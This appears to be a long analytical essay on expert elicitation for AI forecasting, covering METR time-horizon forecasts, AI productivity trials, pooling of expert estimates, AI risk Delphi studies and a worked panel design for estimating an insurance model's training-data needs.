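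In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to show how an AI's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success 80 per cent of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run pace.

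The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

Estimates of how far the horizon has moved since then depend on who is measuring. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

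Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises an estimate that the leading model had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. The estimate comes from converting scores on a wider index of benchmarks into METR's units. If it is right, all three groups' forecasts for December were already too low by a factor of about eight or nine. OpenAI's and Google's estimates from their own internal work imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on the messier tasks their staff do, so the 26.7-hour figure is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. LEAP's question was about METR's benchmark, so the internal estimates can't be used to defend the forecasts, but they matter to anyone who wants to use a time horizon as an input to a model of the economy.

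### Judging the speed-up from AI

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 tested judgments about how AI affects the time programming tasks take. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen set of tasks. They expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

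Expressed as speed-ups, the programmers' estimate was 1.25, the specialists' prediction was about 1.6, and the measured value was 0.84. Some models cannot produce a forecast from a speed-up below one. For example, the formula that Lifland and colleagues use for the time until full automation takes the logarithm of a ratio with the present speed-up minus one in the denominator, so it gives no answer when the speed-up is below one.

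The trial was small and the tools are now old, so 0.84 is no guide to the effect of AI today. The size of the misjudgment matters more. The programmers changed their estimate by only four points after finishing the tasks, and in 2026 METR put the overestimate at about 40 percentage points. Discussion among the sixteen probably wouldn't have helped much, because they all had the same false impression of their own work. They hadn't misread the question, and none of them had the missing fact to share with the others.

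METR's second trial, in late 2025, ran into difficulty because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, as described earlier. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result covers a single task and compares two models, so it can't replace an estimate of the speed-up over working without AI. A series of such comparisons could provide that estimate, but only if it went back to a model that someone had tested against unaided work.

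METR's *Notes* list other approaches. Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by METR staff to look for an upper limit on the time saved. Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day implies a more than twofold speed-up for individual researchers.

Between the trial and the pilot, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026. It asked separately about the speed and value of their work because AI may lead people to do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might hardly matter to the project. The median answer for speed was 3x, while the median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

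The difference changes the forecast by about a year. With Kokotajlo's other medians from August, a present speed-up of 3 gives 16 months until full automation of coding, and a speed-up of 1.4 gives 28 months. A structured elicitation is supposed to specify which of these quantities the model requires.

METR had reasons to doubt the value estimates as well. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect had overstated the gain. Looking back, respondents also put the value gain in March 2025 at 1.3, close to what the programmers in the trial wrongly believed at about the same time, although the two groups were answering different questions.

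METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier misjudgment and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or have work that AI helps less. If knowing about past errors does lower people's estimates, panel organisers could show experts the results of the 2025 trial. It would be better to ask experts to predict the results of the next trial and tell them how they did before asking them to estimate today's speed-up.

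### Inputs that later data overtook

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reviewed several older forecasts, including one from Tom Davidson's takeoff model. With Davidson's original inputs, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His low growth assumptions therefore made the original forecast roughly a decade later than it would otherwise have been.

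Those rates were easier to judge than most of the model's inputs because researchers track them, and two or three years were enough to show the error. Nobody has yet observed the inputs that involve more guesswork, such as the training requirement that Davidson and Cotra derived by comparing AI with the brain. Even the new data are partly estimates, and Anthropic has since disclosed that outsiders usually overestimated its training computation.

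According to the project, forecasts based on comparisons with the brain have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which now seems plausible to many people. It is too early to tell whether they were right, however, and the method leaves a lot to judgment. Hans Moravec used the same approach, and his 1988 forecast was 2010 while his 1999 forecast was 2040.

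The project's own estimates are a more recent test. Its December 2025 model predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than its April 2025 model did. Most of the change came from modelling AI's contribution to research differently, including smaller speed-ups before full automation. Eli Lifland then moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

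The team later derived a research speed-up of 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and this figure was evidence in the opposite direction. Although the team were specialists and had modelled the parameter in detail, their distribution was still too low or too narrow.

The size of the error depends on an uncertain measurement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra progress, the low end would mean a research speed-up of only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

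### Which errors could a protocol have reduced?

Some errors were in the width of the distributions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the 50 per cent time horizon for the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if it could be measured at all (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026).

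A lognormal curve fitted to the upper half of her January forecast implies only about a 1 per cent chance of 100 hours or more. A facilitator could have asked her to imagine that the horizon had passed 100 hours and explain how. She already suspected that the trend was accelerating, so the question might have led her to widen her upper range. IDEA and SHELF use a milder version of this technique, in which experts give limits before best guesses.

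Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on calibration questions could have helped in the 2022 tournament, where specialists gave the four AI results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. The calibration questions would have had to be about AI, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects. Weights could also have changed the combined forecast for the coding benchmark, where a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030, almost twice the experts' median.

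What pooling can't fix is an error that everyone shares. Let $x_i$ be the logarithm of forecaster $i$'s estimate, $m$ the average of these logarithms and $t$ the logarithm of the truth. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (m - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - m)^2.$$

The left side is the typical squared error of one forecaster. Averaging removes the last term, which is the disagreement, and leaves the first term on the right unchanged. LEAP's three groups had median forecasts of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. If the true value were Naam's 26.7 hours, the disagreement between the groups would make up about a thousandth of the squared error. Individuals within each group disagreed more, but taking medians had already removed most of that disagreement.

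Other pooling rules are no better here. Any weighted average of probabilities lies between the lowest and the highest, so weighting the tournament's two groups could have raised the Olympiad probability to 8.6 per cent at most. Extremizing would have made the forecast worse. Squaring the odds, for example, would have turned 8.6 per cent into 0.9 per cent.

The forecasters' shared error on the benchmarks seems to have been assuming that AI would keep improving at roughly its past pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models to improve. The Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizons mostly cover these subjects. Checking whether a robot has fitted a pump correctly is slower and more expensive, so underestimates of coding benchmarks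 don't justify cutting the panel's estimate of the boiler robot's data requirement by a factor of eight.

A panel could instead give separate estimates for two scenarios, one in which AI progress continues at its past pace and one in which that pace doubles, along with a probability for each. This would make the assumption about pace explicit, which a single median does not, and the forecaster could update the probabilities as new results came in.

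### Panels that nobody can score yet

Estimates from the two largest structured exercises about AI risk described here cannot be checked against known answers. In SaferAI's study, Murray and colleagues broke the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the harm from a successful attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change with AI systems of different abilities, as measured by scores on hacking benchmarks. They gave best estimates and intervals in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The procedure was close to IDEA, though Murray and colleagues call it a modified Delphi.

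The analysts ran the whole model separately with each expert's answers and then combined the results, which kept each expert's assumptions together. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups to attack 100 times a year each, and another expects 100 groups to attack 10 times a year each. Both expect 1,000 attacks a year. Averaging their inputs first would give 55 groups attacking 55 times each, or 3,025 attacks, about three times what either expert expects.

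Because of the workload, the nine experts estimated AI's effects in only one of nine attack scenarios. Simulated experts did the other eight, and a human specialist checked their answers for implausible values. The groundwork alone included choosing the scenarios, building the baselines, having specialists review them and selecting the benchmarks.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Part of this difference arises because probabilities can't go above one. Estimates of 2 and 20 per cent for one step of an attack are only 18 points apart, but they change the expected damage tenfold, just as estimates of 10 and 100 attackers do. The answers also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. This pattern is more informative, because it suggests that the experts had less shared basis for their estimates when they imagined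 systems beyond those they knew. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the other, much larger exercise, a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the following five years. The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for ten kinds of harm. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

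The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. With the pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms or privacy as examples of a catastrophe. These are very different events. A wave of fraud or cyberattacks might cross the financial threshold without killing anyone, and people could argue for years about whether privacy had collapsed.

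The figures are also hard to add up. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10 per cent and six at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 89\%.$$

If the risks overlapped completely, so that one event counted under every heading, their combined probability could be as low as 10 per cent. The experts may have believed that the risks overlapped completely, not at all, or partly. These probabilities are also group averages, and an average can exceed 10 per cent when nine people in ten say 2 per cent and the tenth says 90.

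The Delphi rounds couldn't settle either point. The study could have added one question asking each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind, and published the medians and quartiles of the answers. If it had also asked a separate question about each type of threshold, researchers could partly score the forecasts in 2030.

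## A worked design for a data requirement and a transfer rate

Suppose an insurer wants to forecast how soon a named AI model could settle household claims. This is office work, which is easier to record than boiler repair because most of it happens on a screen. The forecast needs two inputs. $D$ is the number of hours of recorded expert work the model needs to reach 80 per cent success, and $t$ is the share of those hours that training on motor claims would replace.

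### The two target questions

"80 per cent success" can mean that a model meets 80 per cent of the individual scoring items or that it passes 80 per cent of tasks in full, and the two measures can give very different results. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on successful solutions to 400 finance tasks. On 75 new tasks, the model met 85.3 per cent of the scoring items but passed only 21.3 per cent of the tasks in full.

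*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) contains 80 finance tasks that would take a professional an average of 16.6 hours each. A typical task has 57.5 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The best model passed 23.9 per cent of the time. If the criteria were independent, a model would have to meet 99.6 per cent of them to pass 80 per cent of such tasks. An insurer needs whole claims settled correctly, so the question should be about whole claims.

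The unit needs defining too. The recordings in *Work2Skill* (2026) combine screen video with mouse and keyboard events. In robotics, *Zetta-RSR* (2026) counts 600 human demonstrations as 24 hours, and converts 1,500 trajectories, some of them simulated, into 60 "demo-equivalent" hours. The paper points out that these hours don't all have equal training value. The insurer's question should count only hours in which a person does real work:

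> A team fine-tunes model M, as released on 1 March 2027, on screen, mouse and keyboard recordings of experienced staff settling household insurance claims. It increases the total hours of recordings by 10% at a time and tests the model on 100 new claims after each increase. A claim counts as a success if two senior claims handlers agree that the result meets every item on the attached checklist. How many hours of recordings will the team have used when the model first succeeds on at least 80 claims in two consecutive tests?

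Requiring the model to pass two tests in a row makes it less likely that one lucky result will end the count early. The experts first give the probability that the model meets this requirement within a million hours, and then estimate how many hours it would need if it does. For $t$, they suppose that this team needed 15,000 household hours and estimate how many a second team would need if it first trained the model on 5,000 hours of motor claims. If the answer is 6,000, $t$ is 0.6. The organisers should allow answers above 15,000, which make $t$ negative.

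### What the experts read

Before answering, each expert receives a short briefing that explains the purpose, the questions and the scoring method, along with a form for declaring interests. The organisers hold back the evidence on learning curves until everyone has given their first answers. As Hanea and Nane point out, background material must never contain the answers to calibration questions.

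The evidence pack can be brief, because few studies bear directly on $D$ or $t$. One of the most useful learning curves comes from *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-27B to operate specialised scientific software. Each training sample was one screen and the action that followed.

| Training samples | Success on a benchmark of scientific software |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
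| 10,000 | 36.5% |
| 20,000 | 55.0% |
| 54,938 | 64.1% |

The gains shrink as the data grow. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) shows the same pattern on ordinary desktop tasks, where the first half of a collection of training videos raised the success rate from 9.3 to 13.3 per cent and the second half raised it to 15.7 per cent.

The evidence on transfer is harder to use. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks. Its success rose by 17.5 percentage points on new office tasks and by 5.8 on a software benchmark. These are gains in success rate, like the one from the pooled robot data, and the experiment didn't include the software training needed to convert them into a share of data. Their ratio, about a third, therefore can't be used as the transfer rate. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) has the same limitation.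 It reports that about 10,300 examples of software engineering raised a model's score on command-line tasks from 47 to 50 per cent.

Transfer can also be harmful. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write notes on what they learned from tasks in one of three fields (customer records, business planning or finance), then use them in the other two. When the notes came from worked answers, the agents did worse than they did without notes in five of the six combinations of fields. When the notes came from scores on the agents' own attempts, they did better in half the combinations. These results are a good reason to allow a negative $t$, although using notes is not the same as training.

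How much training transfers also depends on the direction. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) tested a small model in two simulated markets where it haggled over prices. Training in the first market raised its score in the second from 0.174 to 0.491, while training in the second raised its score in the first only from 0.318 to 0.502. A study of transfer from household to motor claims would therefore be weak evidence about transfer from motor to household claims.

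Researchers can measure $t$ properly if they also train models without the earlier domain. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) does this for six medical tasks. Earlier training reduced the data needed for all six, but transfer was much weaker for a task further from the original data.

### Panel, schedule and cost

The panel has the same make-up as the boiler panel, with four people who have trained computer-using agents, two claims handlers, two specialists in transfer and two superforecasters. Two more specialists test the questionnaire beforehand and can't join the panel, because they have seen the calibration questions.

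The design uses the IDEA procedure with calibration questions added. Experts answer the calibration and target questions with 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles, so that both sets have the same format. They discuss only the target questions.

| Weeks | Work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Writing questions, recruiting, preparing the fine-tuning runs | $45,000 |
| 5 | Trial with two specialists | $2,000 |
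| 6–7 | Training in quantiles, private first answers | $12,000 |
| 8 | Evidence pack, discussion, private second answers on the targets | $8,000 |
| 9–13 | Waiting for results, scoring, pooling, writing up | $15,000 |

The $82,000 total is based on $200 an hour for experts, $1,000 a day for the organisers and $30,000 for computing and grading. These figures are guesses, and the computing bill could easily double.

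Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator be present, in person or on a video call, when experts answer questions whose answers already exist. Experts can answer questions about future results on their own, since there is nothing to look up.

### Fifteen calibration questions

The first six questions below use fine-tuning runs that finish after the experts have answered. The next four use unpublished results from a partner laboratory. The others depend on benchmark results and company disclosures due within weeks. "The older model" means model M's predecessor.

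| | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours of recorded invoice processing for the older model to pass half its tests | Run for the purpose |
| 2 | The same, to pass 70 per cent | Run for the purpose |
| 3 | Hours of recorded expense claims to pass half its tests | Run for the purpose |
| 4 | Question 3, after 300 hours of invoices | Run for the purpose |
| 5 | Question 1, after 300 hours of expense claims | Run for the purpose |
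| 6 | Question 1, after 300 hours of calendar scheduling | Run for the purpose |
| 7 | Hours at which a customer-service agent first passed half its tests | Unpublished run |
| 8 | That agent's success with all its data, given its success with a quarter | Unpublished run |
| 9 | How many times more data a small model needed than a large one for the same score | Unpublished run |
| 10 | Hours of contract review that earlier training on leases replaced | Unpublished run |
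| 11 | Best pass rate on DAYJOB's finance tasks in six weeks | Benchmark |
| 12 | Success of the next open Qwen model on scientific software, without fine-tuning | Benchmark |
| 13 | Best pass rate of any open model on a new set of legal tasks | Benchmark |
| 14 | Share of a company's research compute that goes to running AI researchers | Disclosure |
| 15 | Computation used to train a company's next model | Disclosure |

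The last two questions come from the list of figures that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish. They work only if a company has already committed to a publication date, so the organisers should prepare two or three spares.

The fifteen questions provide less evidence than fifteen independent questions would, because questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 all depend on how hard invoices are for the older model. An expert who misjudges that difficulty will probably miss several of the four, but the calibration score treats the misses as independent. The organisers should also report the score with only one of the four included.

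### Do the questions represent the targets?

The OS-Wizard curve allows a rough check on whether small runs help experts forecast the results of large ones. Someone who knew only the results for 10,000 and 20,000 samples might have expected success to rise another 18.5 points with each further doubling. They would then have predicted 82 per cent success with the full set, where the actual rate was 64.1 per cent, and 80 per cent at about 51,000 samples. Extending the later, flatter part of the curve suggests that reaching 80 per cent would take about 320,000 samples if success rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, or 750,000 if the failure rate follows a power law.

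This example can't serve as a calibration question, since some panel members may have read the paper. But it is a good model for question 8, and it tests the kind of extrapolation that $D$ requires. An expert who allowed for the possibility that the curve would flatten would have done well.

The amount of data available also limits which answers the organisers can measure. With 1,000 hours of invoice recordings, they can settle questions 1 and 2 exactly only if the answers are below 1,000. If they leave out domains that need more data, an expert who always guesses low will look well calibrated. The organisers should choose the domains before they know the results and keep the runs that fall short. If a run stops at 1,000 hours without success, they still know that the answer belongs in the top bin for an expert whose 95 per cent quantile was 800.

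The OS-Wizard data set is also much smaller than a data requirement of 15,000 hours, which is equivalent to about 900 tasks as long as those in DAYJOB. If a person takes ten seconds over each step, the whole data set represents about 150 hours of work, a hundredth of that requirement. Most of its samples came from AI systems exploring the software, so even those 150 hours aren't hours of expert work.

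A statistical model provides another check. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes more than 1,300 complete fine-tuning runs and a program that predicts their results from features of the data and the first 100 training steps. If a similar program beats every expert on questions 1 to 6, those questions may mostly test knowledge of ordinary fine-tuning, which is less useful for a new domain with no data. The analysts could also rank the experts separately on questions 1 to 7 and 8 to 15. If the two rankings are unrelated, weighting the experts equally is safer.

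On balance, these questions are similar enough to the targets to expose severe overconfidence, but the difference in scale is another reason to keep the cutoff for the weights low.

### From two distributions to a forecast

For the arithmetic, suppose that the panel's performance-weighted result for $D$ is the one from the boiler example: 1,200, 15,000 and 230,000 hours at the 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles. Suppose that its quantiles for $t$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The insurer can record 2,000 hours a month, so with $D$ in thousands of hours,

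$$\text{months} = \frac{D(1-t)}{2}.$$

| $D$ (thousand hours) | $t$ | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 230 | 0.6 | 46 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 230 | 0.2 | 92 |

Changing $D$ from its lower to its upper quantile multiplies the wait by about 190, while changing $t$ in the same way multiplies it by only four. If the two are independent, $D$ accounts for about 93 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the wait.

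To get a full distribution, the analyst draws many pairs of values and calculates the wait for each. With lognormal curves for $D$ and $1-t$, the median wait is about 3 months and the 90 per cent interval runs from about a week to 50 months. The curve for $1-t$ gives a 1.5 per cent chance that $t$ is negative, which seems reasonable given the GDPevo results.

The wait of 92 months is well above the upper end because it combines two unlikely values. The forecast so far assumes that the model eventually succeeds. If the panel sees a 15 per cent chance that it won't succeed within a million hours, that possibility accounts for most of the chance of a long wait. The chance of waiting more than two years is 11 per cent if the model eventually succeeds, and $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.11 \approx 24$ per cent overall.

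### When $D$ and $t$ are related

Jackson and colleagues note that most AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, usually without justification. There are arguments for a relationship in either direction between the data requirement and the transfer rate.

If household claims are unlike anything the model has seen, $D$ will be large and motor claims will probably help little. The stock of motor recordings is also fixed, so it covers a smaller share of the requirement when $D$ is large. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a coefficient to convert data from one domain into an equivalent amount in another. If each of the 5,000 motor hours is worth 1.8 household hours, they replace 9,000 household hours. That is 60 per cent of a 15,000-hour requirement but only 4 per cent of a 230,000-hour one, for which the wait is 110 months.

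A large $D$ could also go with a high $t$. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that office training improved general habits, such as checking results and keeping the original instructions in view. If $D$ is large mainly because the model lacks those habits, it could learn many of them from motor claims, which would make $t$ high.

The table shows how much this matters. The correlations apply after both quantities are converted to a normal scale, and the last column assumes that the model eventually succeeds.

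| Correlation between $D$ and $t$ | 95% quantile of the wait, in months | Chance of more than 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 92 | 16% |
| −0.7 | 78 | 15% |
| 0 | 50 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 7% |
| 1 | 23 | 5% |

The median stays at about 3 months throughout, so a forecaster can ignore the correlation when reporting only the median but needs to account for it when estimating the worst case.

Few experts could give a correlation directly, but they can say what their median for $t$ would be if $D$ turned out to be 230,000 hours. An expert whose median stays at 0.6 regards the two as unrelated. With these distributions, an answer of 0.35 implies a correlation of about −0.7, and 0.75 implies about 0.7. Ten parameters would make 45 pairs, so the organisers should ask only about pairs in which both parameters noticeably affect the forecast.

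### What a pilot experiment would save

The sensitivity figures suggest spending money on estimating $D$ first. The insurer could record 1,000 hours of household claims, which takes half a month, and fine-tune the model on 100, 300 and 1,000 hours, both with and without training it on motor claims first. This would cost $100,000, made up of $60,000 for recording at $60 an hour and $40,000 for training and grading.

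Early curves can mislead, as the OS-Wizard example showed, so suppose the pilot only narrows $D$ to within a factor of six either way. If the median doesn't move, the 90 per cent interval for the wait runs from two weeks to 20 months, instead of from one week to 50 months. Learning $t$ exactly, but nothing new about $D$, would leave an interval from one week to 46 months. The pilot would also measure $t$ at a small scale, and $t$ would probably be lower with more household data.

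The pilot's value depends on how the insurer would proceed without it. If the insurer signs a two-year contract for 48,000 hours, it commits $2.9 million and has a 24 per cent chance of ending without a working system, an expected loss of about $700,000. The pilot would pay for itself if it exposed one in seven of those failures in time. If the insurer can cancel at the end of any month and tests the model as it goes, it will notice a flat curve anyway, so a separate pilot adds much less.

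The pilot costs only a little more than the panel. An insurer that can run it should do so first, then ask the panel how the curve continues beyond 1,000 hours. The full design makes more sense for an outside forecaster who has no access to recordings, or for one who needs estimates for a dozen domains and can't run a pilot in each.

### How soon the estimate expires

The data requirement of model M never changes, but people soon stop using the model. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, six months after Qwen3.5-27B. Without fine-tuning, it scored 42.0 per cent on the scientific software, more than the older model reached with 10,000 samples. Some of that gain may reflect training on similar software, but the result suggests that an estimate of $D$ is out of date within about six months, or as soon as a successor appears.

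This affects long waits much more than short ones. Suppose that new models halve the remaining requirement every year and that old recordings keep their value. A 3-month wait shortens only to about 2.6 months, but a 92-month wait shortens to about 24. The upper end of the forecast therefore applies to a model that the insurer would have abandoned years earlier.

The published estimate should carry an expiry date. When it expires, the organisers can send the same experts the latest results and ask only for the ratio of the new model's data requirement to the old one's. If the experts' answers differ widely, the organisers should repeat the whole exercise.

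### Parameters that exist only within a model

Unlike $D$ and $t$, the substitution parameter $\rho$ exists only within an equation, so the organisers have to infer it from experts' answers about research results.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that come close to this. Five researchers imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual rate. They thought that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. If progress is proportional to research effort and labour has a one-third share, the formula from the earlier discussion of compute gives

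$$\text{speed-up} = \left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 900^{\rho} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

A speed-up of 2 implies that $\rho$ is about −0.57, so scarce compute holds research back badly. A speed-up of 20 implies that it is about 0.13, so labour can replace compute fairly well. The range of answers therefore spans both sides of the debate over whether compute will be a bottleneck.

The scenario is too remote for answers to be scored, and one researcher found that a phrase in the questions had several meanings. The doubling questions for managers are better because a company could test them. The analyst infers $\rho$ from one answer, uses it to predict the same manager's answer to another question, and shows her any mismatch. The analyst then runs the forecasting model separately with each expert's value, as SaferAI did with its cybersecurity experts. If an expert rejects the equation, the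 organisers should record her reasons and leave her out of that calculation. Her objection may be a reason to try a second model.

### Judging a published elicitation

A reader who has only the final report can check most of the following in an hour.

- The report gives the exact wording of every question, including the calibration questions and their answers, and the target questions pass the clairvoyant's test.
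- It states how many people the organisers invited, how many took part, who dropped out and what financial interests they had.
- Each expert's answers appear under a codename, before and after discussion. If the answers converged, the report explains what new argument or fact caused it.
- The experts' intervals have a track record. Ten experts who each give fifteen 90 per cent intervals should miss about 15 times out of 150. Forty misses would be a serious warning, and no calibration questions at all means that nobody knows.
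- The calibration questions resemble the targets in subject, format and scale. Questions about runs of 500 hours say little about a requirement of 200,000.
- The report shows the result with equal weights as well as performance weights, and admits it if one person received nearly all the weight.
- It gives the probability that the event never happens separately from the date if it does.
- It says which parameters the analysts treated as independent, and what happens to the upper end of the forecast if they are related.
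- A sensitivity analysis identifies the input that matters most, and the report explains why the organisers didn't measure it.
- The estimate has an expiry date, and the report names the future measurement that will show whether it was right.
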